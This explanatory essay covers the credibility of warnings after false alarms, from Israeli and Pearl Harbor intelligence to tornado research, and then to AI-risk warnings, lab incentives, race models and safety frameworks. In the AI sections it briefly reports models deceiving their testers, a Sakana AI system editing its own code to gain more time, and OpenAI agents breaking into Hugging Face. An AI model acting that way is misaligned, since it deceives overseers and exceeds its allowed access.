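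A leader whose alarm has sounded falsely in two of the past twelve months could easily and mistakenly conclude that its false-alarm rate is about 17 per cent a month. But an alarm with a true rate of 5 per cent will sound falsely at least twice in about 12 per cent of quiet years. Israel's two alarms between December 1972 and May 1973 were just as weak a basis for judging its warning system, even before anyone knew that Sadat's plan for May had been real.

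People also easily confuse the false-alarm rate, the share of quiet months in which the alarm sounds, with the false-alarm ratio, the share of alarms that turn out to be false. In the example, the rate is 5 per cent and the ratio is 85 per cent. A minister who has seen 17 out of 20 alarms prove false may decide that the analysts are guessing, although the alarm is 18 times as likely to sound before an attack as in a quiet month.

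Gat quotes Zeira's explanation of why warnings are hard to believe from a book by the Israeli writer Aviram Barkai. In it, a red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace. After thousands of days, the blue parrot has always been right and the red parrot always wrong. Zeira asked which of them you would believe.

The sensible answer is neither, because neither parrot's forecast ever changes. The red parrot sounds the alarm every day, whether or not war follows, so h and f are both 100 per cent and hearing it does not change the probability of war. The blue parrot's many correct forecasts show only that wars are rare. An alarm is useful to the extent that it sounds more often before an attack than at other times, and counting correct predictions does not measure that. Unlike the red parrot, Elazar did not raise the alarm all the time, since he did not call for mobilisation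 every month. The story does describe how a long quiet period feels to the people living through it, and Gat uses it for that purpose.

### Warnings that prevent the event

A false alarm may also be a warning that worked, because the attacker lost the advantage of surprise and cancelled the war. In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), Avi Shlaim described the resulting paradox, in which analysts whose warning prevents a war are discredited because the war they predicted never came.

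The paradox makes a good alarm's record look worse than it is. In the example above, the alarm was right nine times in 59. Suppose the defender mobilises every time, and three quarters of the attackers see this and stay at home. Only about two of the 59 alarms will come before an attack. A leader who judges the alarm by that record will put the chance of attack at about 4 per cent and stop mobilising. The attackers whom mobilisation used to deter will then have no reason to stay at home.

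To avoid this mistake, a government has to learn why the attack did not happen, and usually only the enemy knows. Israel found out about Assad's request after the war. Until then, an Israeli officer could have wrongly believed either that Egypt never meant to attack, as Zeira did, or that Blue-White had frightened it off.

### Whether people really stop responding

The arithmetic shows how false alarms could reduce belief, but not how much they do. Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, studied this in the laboratory and reported his findings in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again while recording signs of fear such as heart rate. They reacted less strongly to the second threat. But the volunteers could do nothing to protect themselves, so the experiments measured fear rather than action, and people who feel less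 fear can still take shelter.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington did measure what people do. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), they wanted to control how many false alarms each participant experienced, which nobody can do with real storms. Over a series of simulated nights, participants used a temperature forecast and advice on what to do to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. They were paid according to how well they did, with a large penalty for leaving a road untreated on a freezing night. More false alarms made people less inclined to trust and follow the advice, but lowering the number slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost helped more. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

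Tornado warnings provide evidence from real emergencies. About three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, allowing for other differences between storms and places. Earlier researchers had found little sign of a cry-wolf effect, but this study found a large one. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people and injured between 14 and 32 per cent more.

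That result comes from comparing regions, so something else about the regions with many false alarms might explain the deaths. Surveys of what people did have produced conflicting results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, and found that a county's actual ratio did not predict whether people took shelter.

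Both teams found that residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice false alarms and stop trusting warnings. If Trainor's result is right, false alarms may have their effect in some other way, perhaps by making local officials and broadcasters less insistent. Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

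*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* simulates a community whose trust in flood warnings rises and falls with the system's recent successes and failures. In the model, more false alarms led to less preparation and more damage. The simulation cannot show that false alarms reduce trust, because the model assumes they do. It is more useful for showing when the effect would matter most, which was in communities where floods were infrequent. People who are flooded often can draw on their own experience, whereas people who rarely see a flood have little to go on except the record of the warnings. The same should be true of wars, which are rarer still.

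Despite false alarms, warnings have probably saved many lives. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* cites a World Meteorological Organization report that found reported weather disasters increased almost fivefold between 1970 and 2019, while deaths from them fell by two-thirds. The organisation credits better disaster management and the spread of early warning. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the cry-wolf effect in evacuations, told the magazine that a lot of research "hints toward" people becoming more reluctant to respond after false alarms. The effect seems real but modest, and it is hard to find outside the laboratory.

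The false-alarm effect may well be stronger among a few leaders than among the public. Sheltering from a tornado in the basement takes half an hour, and nobody's career suffers if the tornado misses. Calling up an army is expensive, and everybody knows who asked for it. Leaders may also have a respected colleague like Zeira, who said all along that there was no danger and gained influence when he turned out to be right, while a household has no one in that role. But a minister can question the analyst and ask to see the evidence, which a household can't do with a forecaster. That should make it easier to tell a careful warning that failed from a careless one. There are no experiments on ministers to show which of these differences matters more.

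### When an analyst should give a warning

If false alarms make decision-makers less likely to believe later warnings, analysts have to decide which warnings are worth that damage. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) mathematically models an analyst who must repeatedly choose between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting for more evidence. The analyst needs to know the downside of an alert, what would be lost without one, and how much notice the planned response requires. All of these have to be the decision-maker's values, not the analyst's own. Each type of alert corresponds to a planned response, so the analyst knows what the decision-maker will do on hearing it.

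They tried the model on Pearl Harbor, starting on 27 November 1941 and moving forward 12 hours at a time. From their reading of the Navy's documents, they gave an 85.5 per cent chance that the Japanese carriers' next target was Manila Bay and a 9.5 per cent chance that it was Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. The Americans intercepted no radio signals from the carriers after 26 November, and the Navy's intelligence office took this silence to mean that the carriers were in home waters. In the model, silence was also likely if they were far out in the Pacific, and less likely if they were close to a target in Asia. With each 12 hours of silence, the estimated chance of an attack on Manila fell and the chance of one on Oahu rose.

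The result was an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. Even on 5 December, the model gave only about half a per cent chance of an attack there within four days. An alert was still worthwhile because Blum and Paté-Cornell had set its cost at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise attack on the fleet. They found no documents from 1941 that gave either figure, and say that only their "sense of history" justifies the numbers. But even if the alert had cost a hundred times as much, it would have been worthwhile on 5 December under the simple cost-loss rule.

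The model helps much less with false alarms, because it doesn't really contain any. War with Japan seemed inevitable by then, so Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the attack will come eventually and that an alert can only be too early. The analyst has some reason to wait, because American forces were growing stronger by the week, but loses no credibility by speaking too soon. That may be reasonable for December 1941, but in most crises no war follows. An analyst who advised sending the fleet to sea whenever the chance of attack passed one in 100,000 would give that advice in nearly every crisis, and the admirals would soon treat that analyst as Elazar's colleagues treated him.

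One of the two researchers, Paté-Cornell, had modeled this problem much earlier, in *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986). In that model, people's response to an alert depends on how good they remember previous alerts being. A more sensitive system gives people more time to act, but it also produces more false alerts, which make them less likely to use that time, so the best setting balances these two effects.

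The cost-loss rule can account for this. Let T be the harm a false alarm does by making people less responsive to later alarms. A warning is then worth giving when its probability of being right exceeds (C + T) ÷ (L + T). With a cost of 5 and a loss of 100, as before, a T of 10 raises the threshold from 5 to about 14 per cent, so an alarm with a 15 per cent chance of being right is still just worth giving. If T is 20, the threshold is about 21 per cent and the same alarm is not worth giving.

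The evidence on tornadoes therefore matters in practice. If false alarms do little harm to belief, T is small and analysts should warn freely. An analyst who overestimates T will hold back warnings that a leader would have wanted. Analysts also have a personal reason to overestimate it, because they lose standing when a warning proves false, whereas the whole country suffers if they say nothing and an attack comes. An analyst who reports the probability and leaves the decision to the leader does not have to make this judgment alone.

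### Graded alerts and cheap responses

Leaders who can choose only between doing nothing and calling up the reserves will ignore many warnings that justify something in between. Elazar took a middle course on 5 October 1973. Even (2019) argues in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* that Elazar had a clear approach to managing risk, because he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines a day before the war without being sure it would come. Dayan approved this alert, the highest level for regular forces, but not a call-up of reserves.

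Such half-measures can be worth taking when full mobilisation is not. Suppose a small response costs a tenth as much as full mobilisation and prevents half the loss, so that it costs 0.5 and saves 50 if an attack comes. It is then worth making if the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. The disillusioned leader of the earlier example, who thinks the alarm means only a 4 per cent chance of attack, should therefore make the small response but not the large one. If nothing happens, the leader has lost little and has less reason to resent the next alarm.

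A partial alert can make leaders more confident than its added protection justifies. Chorev, an Israeli colonel, observes that the safer leaders feel with their basic preparations, the more willing they are to take risks and put off further steps. He thinks the Israeli government delayed in 1973 largely because it was confident that it could absorb an Arab attack without excessive losses.

Graded alerts also lose their meaning if officials never lower them. In 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and the government abandoned the scale in 2011. Officials have a reason to leave the level alone, because whoever lowers it may get the blame for the next attack. One remedy is for each alert to expire on a set date unless somebody makes the case for renewing it.

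Numerical probabilities can serve some of the same purpose as graded warnings. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments in which some national security professionals received vague assessments and others received numerical probabilities. Those given numbers were less supportive of risky action and more willing to gather further information, contrary to the common worry among officials that numbers will make decision-makers overconfident. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, putting a number on the estimate made them more overconfident.

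Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested about 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. The officials were far too sure of their judgments and tended to err towards thinking that false statements were true. If warning analysts share that tendency, some of their false alarms come from poor calibration, and scoring their forecasts might reduce these without making anyone less vigilant. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recommends that organisations measure how often their signals give false positives and miss real problems. Counting only the false positives would favour a system that never gives a warning.

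Responding to a false alarm wastes less effort if the response has some other use. In 1941, American commanders noted that sending the fleet to sea on alert would interfere with its training. An alert that doubles as an exercise avoids much of that disruption, and the unit gets practice in turning out even if the alarm is false. Commanders can keep responding through a long run of false alarms only if they use measures that soldiers can repeat many times.

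### Explaining why nothing happened

Whether people still believe warnings after a false alarm may depend on what they are then told. In a 1990 review of research on emergency warnings, the sociologists Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen concluded that false alarms need not reduce the public's response if people understand the reason for them. Mileti and Peek (2000), who studied warnings of nuclear power plant accidents, stress that people act on their own perception of a danger, which changes over time. If officials don't explain a false alarm, people will come up with their own explanation, most obviously that the warning system doesn't work.

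A good explanation of a false alarm identifies which part of the warning system failed. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received an emergency alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and a second message corrected it 38 minutes later. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent the alert by mistake during a drill. That was a reason to doubt the agency's procedures, but not the sensors that detect missiles. This distinction is easy to miss when the event is recorded simply as a false alarm.

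A 2007 article by Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues, listed as a source for the briefing note *False alarms and near misses* (2023), proposed that forecasters distinguish false alarms from close calls. A tornado warning is much better if the tornado touches down in the next valley than if no tornado forms. By that standard, the Israeli alert of May 1973 was a close call, and Zeira's reassurance was nearly wrong.

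A warning can stay credible after its predicted date passes if it also describes the attacker's preparations. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officials announced a date, and Gat notes that the attack came two days later than they had said. They had also described the Russian preparations, so the delay gave them no reason to withdraw the warning. Stalin's informants often gave little more than a date, so each date that passed without an attack made the next one less credible.

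The explanations given after a false alarm can also mislead. A warner whose prediction fails can always say that the alert scared the enemy off, and Shlaim's paradox means that this is sometimes true. But officers in Israel's Southern Command also said that Hamas had been scared off, less than two weeks before it attacked in October 2023. Before accepting this explanation, leaders should want some evidence from the enemy's side, such as an order to stand down or a message asking for more time, like Assad's. They should ask the same of those who predicted that nothing would happen. Zeira had said that Egypt would not attack because it knew it wasn't ready, and when Egypt did not attack, nobody had a pressing reason to check whether he was right about why.

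## False alarms and interested warners in AI

Critics of AI warnings often say that the warners have raised false alarms before. At a conference in late 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because new systems "keep not ending the world". The usual examples are OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its language model GPT-2, a Google engineer's 2022 claim that a chatbot was sentient, a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and predicted dates for human-level AI that have passed. These examples involve quite different kinds of claim, and an uneventful year is strong evidence against some of them but almost no evidence against others.

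### What the warners said

Few warnings of AI disaster have plainly proved false, though only a warning that names an event and a date can do so. One writer who shares the safety movement's fears asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and judged that none of the replies qualified. This was a weak search, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. The closest case was a claim by the protest group StopAI, which reportedly once said that every model above a certain size risked causing human extinction, when companies had already released larger ones.

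Forecasts of AI's abilities have failed more clearly. Elon Musk predicted in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. He was wrong, though he set no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AI would surpass people in five to 20 years cannot be proved wrong until 2043, but critics already accuse him of crying wolf.

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because people might use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the model in stages during 2019, ending with the full version in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. It had described a possible risk and taken a temporary precaution, so a harmless release does not show that OpenAI was wrong.

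The open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on and no catastrophe followed, but the letter included no date for one. Critics have some excuse for treating the request as a forecast, because asking for a burdensome precaution implies that the danger justifies it. But even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify one, so the request doesn't imply that the danger is likely.

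Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to feel. Most people think he was wrong, although nobody has a test to settle it. His warning may have been early, because the question gets harder to dismiss as models improve. Other early warnings have since gained support. Yoshua Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that some leading models now show early signs of deception and cheating.

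### The case for discounting

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and security at Georgia Tech, argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that suspicion is the sensible response to warnings about AI, because too many people gain from exaggeration. Promises of paradise and warnings of apocalypse both help to sell AI, and the safety rules that big companies ask for would make it harder for small ones to compete. Defence contractors profit from the prospect that China or Russia will win the race, so he is also suspicious of warnings about rivals. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, which is speech meant to persuade by someone who does not care whether it is true, and does not accuse everyone of lying.

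By Bayes' rule, an alarm is weaker evidence of danger if the warner's incentives lead to more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is seriously dangerous, and that a disinterested tester raises the alarm over 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones. A model that sets off this tester's alarm has a 67 per cent chance of being dangerous. If a company that likes to look powerful raises the alarm over 90 per cent of its dangerous models and 45 per cent of its harmless ones, the chance is only 18 per cent.

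Even so, 18 per cent is nearly twice the 10 per cent the listener started with. Churchill's warning was true, even though Stalin was right about Britain's motives when he dismissed it.

Lindsay also puts the chance of AI that exceeds people in every area at approximately zero, whether by 2027, 2030 or 2041. An argument about motives can't support a number like that, and progress over the next year counted against it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His forecast hasn't failed, since no system yet exceeds people at everything. He also warned that an AI crash might be near and could do more harm than superintelligence. A year later Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share listing on record,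 but it is too early to call his warning a false alarm.

### What a quiet year should cost a warner

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, argues on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that a good lookout will raise many false alarms, up to 99 for each wolf if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm. She points out that the boy in the fable was lying, but people now accuse anyone whose sincere warning comes to nothing of "crying wolf." Grace thinks it is a mistake to answer this charge by saying that nobody in the AI safety movement raised an alarm over early GPT models, though she has been tempted to. That reply, she argues, implies that a single unfulfilled warning is a disgrace, and people who believe that will keep quiet about real risks.

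In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the shepherd and the villagers have different stakes. If the flock is worth a hundred runs up the hill to the shepherd but only ten to a villager, an alarm that is right one time in 20 is worth raising for the shepherd but not worth answering for the villager. A safety researcher and a finance minister may disagree about a pause in AI development for the same reason, without either being irrational.

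Grace also sees that people who only ever claim small probabilities could escape blame for ever. She would keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them. One standard method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A warner who gives disaster a 10 per cent chance every year adds 0.01 to their total in each quiet year, and a sceptic who says zero adds nothing. If disaster comes, the warner adds 0.81 and the sceptic adds 1. The sceptic leads through every quiet year, but one disaster puts the warner ahead if fewer than 19 quiet years came before it.

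Nobody would be left to check a prediction of human extinction if it came true, so people who warn of the largest dangers can be judged only on their smaller predictions about earlier events, such as when models would first deceive their testers.

### The Lemoine effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue that an early warning can do harm even when people are right to reject it. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the most easily alarmed person always raises the alarm first, and too early. Others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved and the alarm should be taken seriously, people are used to dismissing it.

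Warnings can start early without any psychological cause. If a danger grows slowly and a hundred engineers would each speak up at a different level of evidence, the first to speak will be the one who needs the least. The public therefore first hears of the danger while the evidence is still too weak for the other engineers to speak up.

The evidence that dismissing warnings becomes a habit is weaker. The main example is a model's claim to be conscious, which makes decent people start to worry in science fiction. Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and OpenAI's rules of April 2025 barred ChatGPT from making confident claims about the subject or bringing it up unprompted. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these models were conscious, but object that the companies changed what the models said and did nothing about the underlying question. But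 a company that was honestly unsure could reasonably give the same instructions, since a model that learned from human writing may claim to have feelings whether or not it has any.

They add that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude had deceived their testers, that a system from the company Sakana AI had tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task, and that the world did nothing in response. Events in 2026 count partly against their argument. These small incidents were well known when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet members of Congress reacted within days and OpenAI later halted some of its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international means of slowing development. The Lemoine effect is probably strongest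 for questions such as sentience, which no observation would settle, and weaker when the harm turns up on another company's servers.

### Warners with something to sell

An AI company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful, so the warning can help sell it. Richard Sorge, who warned Stalin, and Benjamin Siman-Tov, the Israeli lieutenant who saw through Egypt's exercise, had no such commercial interest. Allies sometimes had an interest in being believed, as Britain did in 1941, but they weren't selling what they warned about.

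Businesses have used fear before, mostly against competitors. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who had invested in direct current, staged public electrocutions of animals to turn Americans against his rival's alternating current, although he seems to have sincerely believed that alternating current was dangerous. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the publicity around Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase that the engineer Gene Amdahl coined in the 1970s for the marketing of his former employer, IBM. But IBM's salesmen spread doubts about other companies' machines, and frightening people about your own product is a stranger way to sell it.

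The accusation that people warn about AI out of self-interest is older than the current companies' success. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the charge that Musk warned about AI to increase sales or win the AI race, and answers that he had given $10 million to AI safety two years before anyone made that charge. The reply is weak, because a gift from a very rich man doesn't rule out a self-interested motive later. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) stresses the opposite bias, that people who build AI for a living have reason to play down its dangers because they stand to lose from regulation.

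In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he has a commercial interest too. Lusthaus (2026) reports that sceptical experts dismissed the Mythos news as a "nothingburger". But companies using the model found thousands of serious flaws, so the alarm was accurate even if it was also good advertising.

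The sceptics have a stronger case when they criticise what companies leave out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes the model's testing and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the card told an alarming story about the model without mentioning the prompts and interventions of the people involved. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and readers who repeat the stories give the product free publicity.

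Fear doesn't seem to sell AI to the general public. In an NBC poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of respondents said the benefits of AI were not worth the risks, according to Fast Company Middle East. Investors and business customers may react differently.

Lindsay's suggestion that companies want regulation to keep out small competitors fits poorly with their lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would presumably have welcomed the audits. But the lobbying raises the question of how seriously OpenAI's management takes its own warnings.

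### Companies that delayed their own work

A warning is easier to believe when the warner gives something up to act on it, because a company that saw no danger would have no reason to make that sacrifice. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

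Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. This doesn't prove that caution costs the company nothing, or even helps its business, though sceptics could read it that way. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and one morning's trading can't separate investors' reactions to the two stories. A delay would hurt the company mainly by letting competitors gain ground, which would show up later.

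The announcement was also hard to check. In a discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked how anyone could know that it wasn't "safety-washing", since the company might have reached a natural break between stages of training. Another answered that an insider would expose a sham, which is some protection but leaves outsiders depending on a leak. In February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to pause when its safety measures lagged behind, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on.

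Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days, which suggests how much a company will give up when it acts alone.

OpenAI's pause in August is weaker evidence of sincerity because it followed a public embarrassment. Employees whose warnings go against their own financial interest, as Jacob Coxon's did, are more convincing. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

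### Two laboratories with private alarms

Companies must also decide whether to believe one another. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two competing laboratories, each with a warning system that gives it evidence the other doesn't have. Each laboratory chooses whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other, which may suspect it of exaggerating the danger.

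The model produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's past keeps it in a state after conditions have changed. Because the laboratories fear losing their place in the race, they keep their risk threshold for acting too high, so even a compelling warning fails to bring joint action.

An example with invented numbers shows how fear of falling behind can delay action. Suppose a safety project costs 10, falling behind costs another 30, and the disaster it would prevent costs 100. A laboratory with no competitor should act when the risk passes 10 per cent. One that expects its competitor to keep going will wait until the risk passes 40 per cent. If both see a risk of 30 per cent, neither acts, though both would gain if they acted together.

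A laboratory might try to break the deadlock by showing its competitor only the most alarming evidence. The model implies this can backfire, because selective disclosure undermines trust in the evidence they share. A competitor that receives the three worst results can't tell whether they came from three tests or from 50. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the competitor is close to verifying the evidence for itself. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one of them could often repeat another's test on its own next model. Chinese laboratories, which he says are up to a year behind, might have to wait longer before they could check the warning themselves.

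Better information about competitors can also do harm. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, summarises a model of firms deciding when to stop racing. In the model, firms that have little trust in each other race to disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection of whether a competitor has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Once detection is fast enough, the firms stop and stay stopped.

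### Who would stop believing, and after what

The polls give little sign that the public has grown tired of AI warnings. Disbelief would probably do more damage among the few officials who decide on a response and answer for its cost, as it did among Israeli leaders after May 1973. The closest parallel in AI so far is the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. If officials ordered another such suspension and the flaw behind it proved trivial, its opponents would gain standing, as Eli Zeira did. At present, officials resist mainly because of China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and a conspicuous false alarm would give him a second argument.

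Predicting a date and getting it wrong would hurt a warner most, because everyone can see the mistake. Exaggeration does more lasting harm once it is discovered, and that harm is deserved. In the online debate *Should we cry “wolf”?*, one participant argued that listeners are right to stop trusting people who stretch the truth to get attention, and that these people also damage their own ability to describe what is happening.

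People may mistake a successful warning for a false alarm because the harm it helped prevent never happened. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing the Year 2000 bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that there had never been a danger. If companies repair the flaws that Mythos found and no wave of attacks follows, people may likewise conclude that Mythos was never dangerous.

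Independent testers would reduce suspicion about warners' motives. But if dangerous models are as rare as surprise attacks, even honest testers will build up a long record of apparent false alarms.

Testers also depend on the companies for access. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* objects that the laboratories control what outside evaluators examine and how the results reach the public. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei now wants compulsory testing and evaluators with "employee-like access". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends random spot checks and a log of everything withheld, recording why it was withheld, who may see it and when to reconsider the decision. With such a log, an official shown three alarming results would at least know if 47 others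 had been withheld. The paper concedes that well-funded organisations may still produce convincing but hollow paperwork.

Checking works best for claims about what a model can do now, such as Mythos's ability to find flaws. Nobody can test Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate, so listeners will keep judging it partly by who employs him.

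## Whether pre-committed responses beat better collection on AI

Shifting spending from collecting information about AI to settling responses in advance makes sense only where disbelief is the main reason warnings would fail. If disbelief usually defeats warnings of attack, the record seems to support that shift, but disbelief may be the main problem for some AI dangers and not for others.

### Finding the weakest link

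Suppose, with invented figures, that a government has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous advance in AI. Its leaders have a 30 per cent chance of believing the report, and if they believe it, a 50 per cent chance of acting in time. The chance that the warning protects anyone is the product:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12

Raising detection to 95 per cent would lift protection from 12 to about 14 per cent, while doubling the chance that a warning is believed would lift it to 24 per cent.

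The answer changes if detection is poor. Suppose the danger is a rival state's best model, which the rival keeps secret, and the chance of detecting it is only 20 per cent. Protection is then 3 per cent. Raising detection to 80 per cent would quadruple protection, while doubling belief would only double it. Improving any link by some factor improves the whole chain by the same factor, so the best link to improve depends on how much room each has to grow and what the improvement costs. Detection at 80 per cent can grow by at most a quarter, but belief at 30 per cent could more than triple.

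The calculation treats the links as independent, but they aren't. Erik Dahl reads the record as showing that policymakers are more receptive to precise warnings than to vague ones. If the collection that raised detection to 95 per cent also produced documents specific enough to raise belief from 30 to 50 per cent, protection would reach 24 per cent, the same level as doubling belief directly would achieve.

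If officials had a trigger and always honoured it, protection would equal detection, which is 80 per cent in the first example and 20 per cent in the second. A trigger therefore can't protect a government that doesn't detect the danger. Without a trigger, raising detection from 80 to 95 per cent adds about two points of protection, because leaders ignore most of the extra warnings. With a trigger that officials always honour, the same improvement adds all 15 points. Contrary to the simple policy, fixing the response in advance is a reason to buy more intelligence.

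Only a standing measure works without detection. A standing measure that prevented 13 per cent of the expected harm would do slightly better than the whole chain in the first example. Against the secret model, preventing 4 per cent would be enough to do better than the chain.

### Aid that a forecast releases

Relief agencies have more experience with triggers than anyone in AI policy. The 2011 famine in southern Somalia killed about 258,000 people, according to a 2013 estimate by Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson, although forecasters had been warning of a severe food crisis since 2010. Rob Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk* (2013), a Chatham House report, blamed late responses on the incentives of donor governments. Officials would look wasteful if they paid early for a crisis that never came, but they ran little political risk by waiting for the famine.

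Some agencies now agree beforehand which forecast will release money, how much, and to whom. In July 2020 forecasts for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh passed the agreed level, and the UN's World Food Programme sent about 53 dollars each to more than 23,000 families. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that recipients were 36 per cent less likely than similar families to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and were still eating better three months later.

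The families were not chosen at random, and the study mainly compared early money with no money, so it provides little evidence on whether early payment beats late payment. A randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria tested this more directly by paying some families before the floods and others afterwards. Balana and colleagues (2023) reported in *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* that families paid early took more precautions and resorted less to harmful ways of coping.

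Triggers have also failed badly. In 2015 Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, which pays when a computer model estimates from rainfall data that enough people will go hungry. After a severe drought, the government counted about 6.5 million people in need of food, but the model estimated roughly 21,000, so the insurance did not pay. According to ActionAid's *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017), the model assumed that farmers grew a slow-maturing maize when many had switched to a faster kind. The agency corrected the model and paid about 8 million dollars, months after the government had declared a disaster. People had to notice the error and persuade the agency to fix it, which is the sort of argument a trigger is meant to avoid.

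The World Bank's pandemic insurance had accurate figures but very strict conditions for paying out. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, but the insurance paid nothing because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, after the disease had spread around the world.

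Flood aid has several advantages that a trigger for AI would lack. A gauge measures the river, floods come often enough for forecasters to check their predictions, and a needless payment of 53 dollars still helps a poor family. AI has had no series of disasters from which to calibrate a trigger, and halting a company's work is expensive. Unlike a river, companies and rival states can also adapt to a rule.

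### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The nearest equivalent in AI is the safety framework, in which a company commits to adopting specific protections once its models reach a stated level of ability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to block such requests more reliably and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more closely, or pause if it could not do so in time.

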